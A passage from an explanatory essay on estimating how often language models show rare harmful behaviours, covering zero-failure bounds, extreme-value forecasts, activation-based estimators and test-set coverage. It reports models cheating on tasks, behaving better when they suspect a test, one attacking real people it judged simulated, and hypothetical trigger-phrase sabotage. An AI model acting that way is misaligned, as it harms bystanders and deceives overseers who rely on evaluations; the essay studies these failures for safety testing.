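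A model is also too small to store a separate response for each text. One with 10 billion parameters of 16 bits each fits into 20 gigabytes, so its responses must come from rules that many contexts share. But shared rules don't guarantee that similar contexts get similar responses. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) gives the extreme example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. SHA-256 is a short, public procedure for scrambling data. Changing one letter of the input changes the whole output, and finding an input that produces a chosen output is computationally infeasible.

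The number of dispositions also depends on how finely we describe them. Refusing to help make dangerous substances could be one disposition, or it could be 3,800 if a tester distinguishes 19 substances, 20 languages and 10 styles of request. At the finest level, two contexts count as different if the model's next-token probabilities differ at all, so nearly every text has its own disposition. No level of detail is the correct one, so the total isn't fixed, and testers can't say what share of a model's dispositions they have tested. They can get a definite answer if they ask how often a specific behaviour occurs across a specified range of contexts.

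### No failures in 100,000 tests

Suppose testers draw 100,000 contexts at random from the ones a model will meet in use, and a harmful behaviour never occurs. If its true rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{100{,}000}$. The chance falls to 5% when

$$p \approx \frac{3}{100{,}000},$$

so this is the 95% upper bound on the rate. For any large number of tests $n$ without a failure, the bound is about $3/n$.

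At a billion queries a day, a rate of 3 in 100,000 means 30,000 cases a day. The true number could be zero, but the testers can't distinguish zero from 30,000 with these tests. To be 95% confident that the behaviour occurs less than once a day on average, they would need about 3 billion tests without a failure. The bound holds only if the grader recognises every case. If the grader overlooks half of them, the bound doubles to 6 in 100,000.

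A sample can also help testers estimate how often they would meet something new. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the statistician I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the number of things seen exactly once. Suppose testers assign each of 10,000 conversations to one behaviour, and 400 behaviours turn up only once. The estimated chance that the next conversation shows a new behaviour is

$$\frac{400}{10{,}000} = 4\%.$$

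Of the 10,000 conversations, 400 show a behaviour that appears in none of the others, so a conversation has about a 4% chance of showing a behaviour that the rest don't.

The other 96% is the share of occurrences covered, not the share of behaviours. The missing 4% could consist of about 4,000 behaviours that each occur once in 100,000 conversations, or 4 million that each occur once in 100 million. The estimate also depends on how finely the testers categorise behaviours. If they used finer categories and 2,000 behaviours turned up only once, the same conversations would give a 20% chance of something new. Neither estimate shows whether a new behaviour is likely to be harmful.

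### Forecasting from near misses

A test that produces no harmful output can still be informative if the model came close to producing one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used such near misses to forecast how models would behave over many more queries than they had tested.

A chatbot normally samples its output at random, so a query that nearly always gets a refusal may occasionally get dangerous instructions. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that one sampled output shows a given behaviour. Two queries may both get refusals in a test even if the elicitation probability is 1 in 100 for one and 1 in a billion for the other.

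With more queries, the highest elicitation probability among them tends to rise. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

which is higher for more dangerous queries. They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three kinds of distribution. The researchers assume it is the Gumbel distribution, for which the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above $\psi$ is roughly a straight line at the high end:

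$$\log \Pr(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b.$$

They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend the line. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. On this line, $-\log Q(n)$ shrinks by the same factor each time $n$ grows tenfold.

For example, suppose $Q$ is $10^{-4}$ for one query in 100 and $10^{-3}$ for one in 1,000. The size of the exponent has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of three quarters. Applying that factor again for each further tenfold increase gives the forecast:

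| One query in | Size of exponent | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 1.27 | 5.4% |

Forecasts like this are sensitive to a few values. If the probability for one query in 1,000 were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for one in 100,000 would rise from 2.1% to 5.9%.

The case for the Gumbel distribution is mainly empirical. Jones and colleagues also draw a loose analogy between searching more queries and optimising for longer, based on the scaling laws of language model training, in which the logarithm of the loss falls steadily as the logarithm of the compute rises. The analogy makes the choice plausible but doesn't establish it, and they suggest that future forecasts could test which of the three distributions fits best.

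### How far the forecasts reached and how they erred

In their main experiment, the researchers used 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training wrote 100,000 queries designed to get an answer. The researchers tested these queries on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the corresponding base models. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a key word in it. This measure misses responses that give the same information in other words.

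They fitted the forecasts to between 100 and 1,000 queries and compared the forecasts with the results for up to 90,000 others. Their comparison method fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries in the evaluation. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means being off by a factor of ten.

| What they forecast | Gumbel method | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
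| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a given elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The log-normal method did worse because its curve depends mostly on ordinary queries, while the risk comes mostly from a few extreme ones. The Gumbel method improved with more queries. When it used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, its forecast was within a factor of ten 86% of the time.

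Across all the sizes they tested, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Most of the probabilities were very small, so even these misses were small in absolute terms. But a factor of 3,000 would matter a great deal to a developer deciding whether a model is safe at a billion queries a day.

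The Gumbel forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal ones. Forecasts that are too low would give developers false reassurance. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so the Gumbel method tends to be cautious.

Low elicitation probabilities can also add up. The chance that at least one of $n$ queries produces a harmful output is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

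If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, this comes to 63%, although no single query works reliably.

Jones and colleagues ran a smaller but more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 full answers to each query and checking them for the key word. They kept only cases in which no evaluation query had an elicitation probability above 0.5. Their forecasts of the highest elicitation probability in deployment had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that it would be no higher than in the evaluation. When the highest probability crossed 0.5 in the larger deployment set, the forecasts predicted it 75% of the time.

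The method also worked when no adversary was trying to provoke the behaviour. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100,000 different system prompts, which are instructions developers use to adapt a model to a job, such as health assistant. They then asked multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The method's estimates of the highest probability of choosing that answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. But a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may not match what it would do in the situation described.

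No forecast reached more than about three orders of magnitude beyond its evaluation, and errors tended to grow the further the forecasts extrapolated. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, so Jones and colleagues understate the difficulty when they argue that forecasting for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot.

The method also needs near misses, meaning requests that raise the probability of the behavior without making it likely. Suppose a model writes sound code but sabotages it when the request contains one odd phrase. The elicitation probability is then almost one for every request with the phrase and almost zero for every request without it, so the ten highest scores in an ordinary evaluation would show no sign of the danger.

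### Rare outputs estimated from activations

Wu and Hilton, at the Alignment Research Center, asked whether a model's internals could help estimate how often it shows behaviours too rare to sample. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. For eight kinds of random input, such as Python tokens ending in a colon, they estimated how often the model's top prediction would be a particular token. They measured the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion samples, and chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs of the model.

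One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects for the search. If an input $x$ has probability $p(x)$ normally and $q(x)$ in the search, each success counts as $p(x)/q(x)$. For example, suppose inputs that produce the token have a total probability of 1 in a million, and the search makes each of them 10,000 times as likely. About 655 of the 65,536 runs then succeed. Counting each success as 1/10,000 and dividing the total by the number of runs gives about 1 in a million, the true probability.

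The other approach doesn't require finding such an input. Wu and Hilton split each of the model's final activations into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose the token appears only when both parts are unusual, and each part is unusual 1 time in 1,000. If the parts are independent, the token has a probability of 1 in a million, so the real activations would probably contain no examples, while the artificial ones would contain about 4,300. But the estimate is too low if the parts tend to be unusual together, and too high if they rarely are.

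Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. However, it often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it found no successful input. The researchers' error measure is undefined at zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, re-examined the same models with an error measure that accepts zeros. They also confirmed that the recombination method makes the two parts uncorrelated but not necessarily independent, and that in practice it overestimates the probabilities of the rarest tokens.

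Their own method searches the activations in stages. It starts with a set of activations, discards those furthest from producing the target token, replaces them with altered copies of the survivors, and repeats this with a higher threshold. If a tenth survive each of seven rounds, the estimated probability is $10^{-7}$. The estimates were less biased than those from recombination, but their accuracy varied more from token to token. Some were far too low because the altered activations followed a fitted distribution that didn't match the real one in its tails. Recombination did better when the error measure penalised underestimates heavily, so a tester worried about catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it.

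These results are far from forecasting dangerous behaviour by a commercial model. They concern single tokens in tiny models, and Wu and Hilton point out that the behaviours people worry about involve long outputs or actions in the world. Recombination is still interesting because it doesn't depend on finding an example, which may be the hardest part when the trigger is hidden.

### Estimates for larger models

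*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to whole answers to estimate how often a model would answer a fixed query harmfully. The researchers make an unsafe version of the model by steering its activations, sample answers from that version, and reweight them to match the original. This could provide the small elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues need without requiring an impractical number of samples per query, but the tester still has to choose the queries.

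Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, vary the prompts instead and need no access to the model's internals. They draw a random vector, use another model's token embeddings to turn it into a string of tokens, and send that string to the target model. They then search in stages for prompts with increasingly severe effects, tracking how probable those prompts were at the start. They studied two effects that waste computing power: extremely long answers and endless repetition. They tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and could estimate a probability with as few as 200 runs.

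The probabilities changed considerably when a different model supplied the embeddings. Eshra and colleagues therefore present them as a controlled way to compare models, not as estimates of how often the problem occurs in use. By contrast, OpenAI's deployment simulation, which they discuss, estimates how often unwanted behaviours occur in conversations that resemble real use, but it becomes imprecise for very rare behaviours.

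### Tests that differ from use

The statistical bounds above apply only to the mix of contexts in the sample. Suppose a behaviour occurs only in one unusual kind of conversation, and in 1% of those. If that kind makes up 1 in 10,000 test conversations but 1 in 100 real ones, 100,000 tests will probably produce no cases. At a billion conversations a day, real use would produce 100,000 cases a day, more than three times the supposed upper bound of 30,000. Running more tests with the same mix would be an inefficient way to find the problem.

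Such differences can arise because users find new applications or attackers keep changing their prompts until something works. Jones and colleagues didn't test their forecasts under either condition. A dictionary's reconstructions also get worse on text unlike its training data.

Training can make a small set of test contexts even less representative. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If so, "honest" may not describe a single disposition. A model could learn to be honest in conversations like those in its training but behave differently as a coding agent. A test that resembled the training would then make the change look broader than it was.

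Models that can recognise a test pose a harder problem. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. According to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can consider this possibility without acting on it. But suppose the same share applied to 100,000 tests without a failure, and a cautious tester disregarded every test in which the model had this suspicion. Only 4,000 tests would remain, and the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from 3 in 100,000 to 3 in 4,000, which is 750,000 failures a day at a billion queries a day. The remaining tests might also not resemble real use.

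How much to discount the tests depends on how a model's behaviour changes when it suspects it is being tested. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) argues that Anthropic has published too little about this. In the company's automated audits, an investigator with interpretability tools examines each transcript, and a judge scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. The scores don't show whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

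*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that directly measured the effect of adding one line to the start of a task. The line stated that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, and the task offered an opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of attempts with the line and 34% without it. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

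A tester who saw only the 7% rate would underestimate the other rate by a factor of about five. But this was one artificial task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with exploitable flaws, so it doesn't behave well in every test.

A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during a UK AISI cybersecurity evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to carry out a software supply chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often used invalid justifications to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

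So the mistaken belief can't fully explain the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. Good behaviour deserves more doubt when the model suspects a test, since a model that behaves well only when tested would also behave well then.

Wu and Hilton suggest a possible way to deal with a model that behaves well only in tests. Testers could define a distribution of inputs broad enough to give some probability, however small, to every context in which the model might be used. They would then estimate the probability of a catastrophic output over that distribution. This probability could be far too small to estimate by sampling, so methods like Wu and Hilton's would have to work on much larger models and much more complicated behaviours.

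### Counting the latents that a test set activates

Dictionaries could help testers check whether their contexts resemble real use. Programmers measure which lines of a program their tests run. Similarly, testers could record which latents are active at least once on a test set and which are active on a large sample of real conversations. If 100,000 latents are active in real use and 70,000 of those are active in the tests, the test set covers 70% of the latents seen in use. Testers could use the other 30,000 to design new tests.

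Latents can reveal differences that people overlook. In Google DeepMind's study of harmful requests, one latent revealed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. Latents that represent being tested would be especially interesting, because if they were active in tests but not in real conversations, that would show that the model can distinguish the two.

The practical difficulty is the amount of data. A test set of 10,000 replies with 500 tokens each and 60 active latents per token produces 300 million activations to examine. A June 2026 update from Anthropic describes dictionaries trained on the average activation over a whole conversation turn. With 60 active latents per turn, the same test set would produce only 600,000 activations.

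The researchers used the word "coverage" for a different comparison, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged which set of latents described a turn more completely. It preferred the turn-averaged latents 77% of the time. But when Sonnet used the latents to pick out a turn from a group of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95% with ordinary ones. Ordinary latents more often represent specific words and phrases from the text. Averaging could therefore hide an odd phrase that triggers a harmful behaviour, even if the dictionary has a latent for that phrase.

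A high share of active latents would also leave several kinds of gap:

- The count can't include features for which the dictionary has no latent. The widest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary lacked latents for about 40% of London's boroughs.
- Absorption makes the count misleading for individual concepts. A test set full of the word "short" might never activate the latent for words beginning with S.
- An active latent doesn't show that anyone checked the resulting behaviour. A conversation can activate latents for computer security without giving the model any opportunity to attack something.

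The largest gap in a test set's coverage is in combinations of latents. A test set might activate the latents for code requests and for an odd phrase many times without activating both together. With 16,384 latents, there are about 134 million pairs. A token with 60 active latents covers 1,770 of them, so covering every pair would take at least 76,000 tokens even if no pair repeated. Covering every group of three would take at least 21 million. Many groups never occur in real text, so fewer need to be covered, but the task is still much harder than these minimums suggest because common groups repeat constantly. A behaviour that depends on ten features at once could easily remain untested even after every latent had been active.
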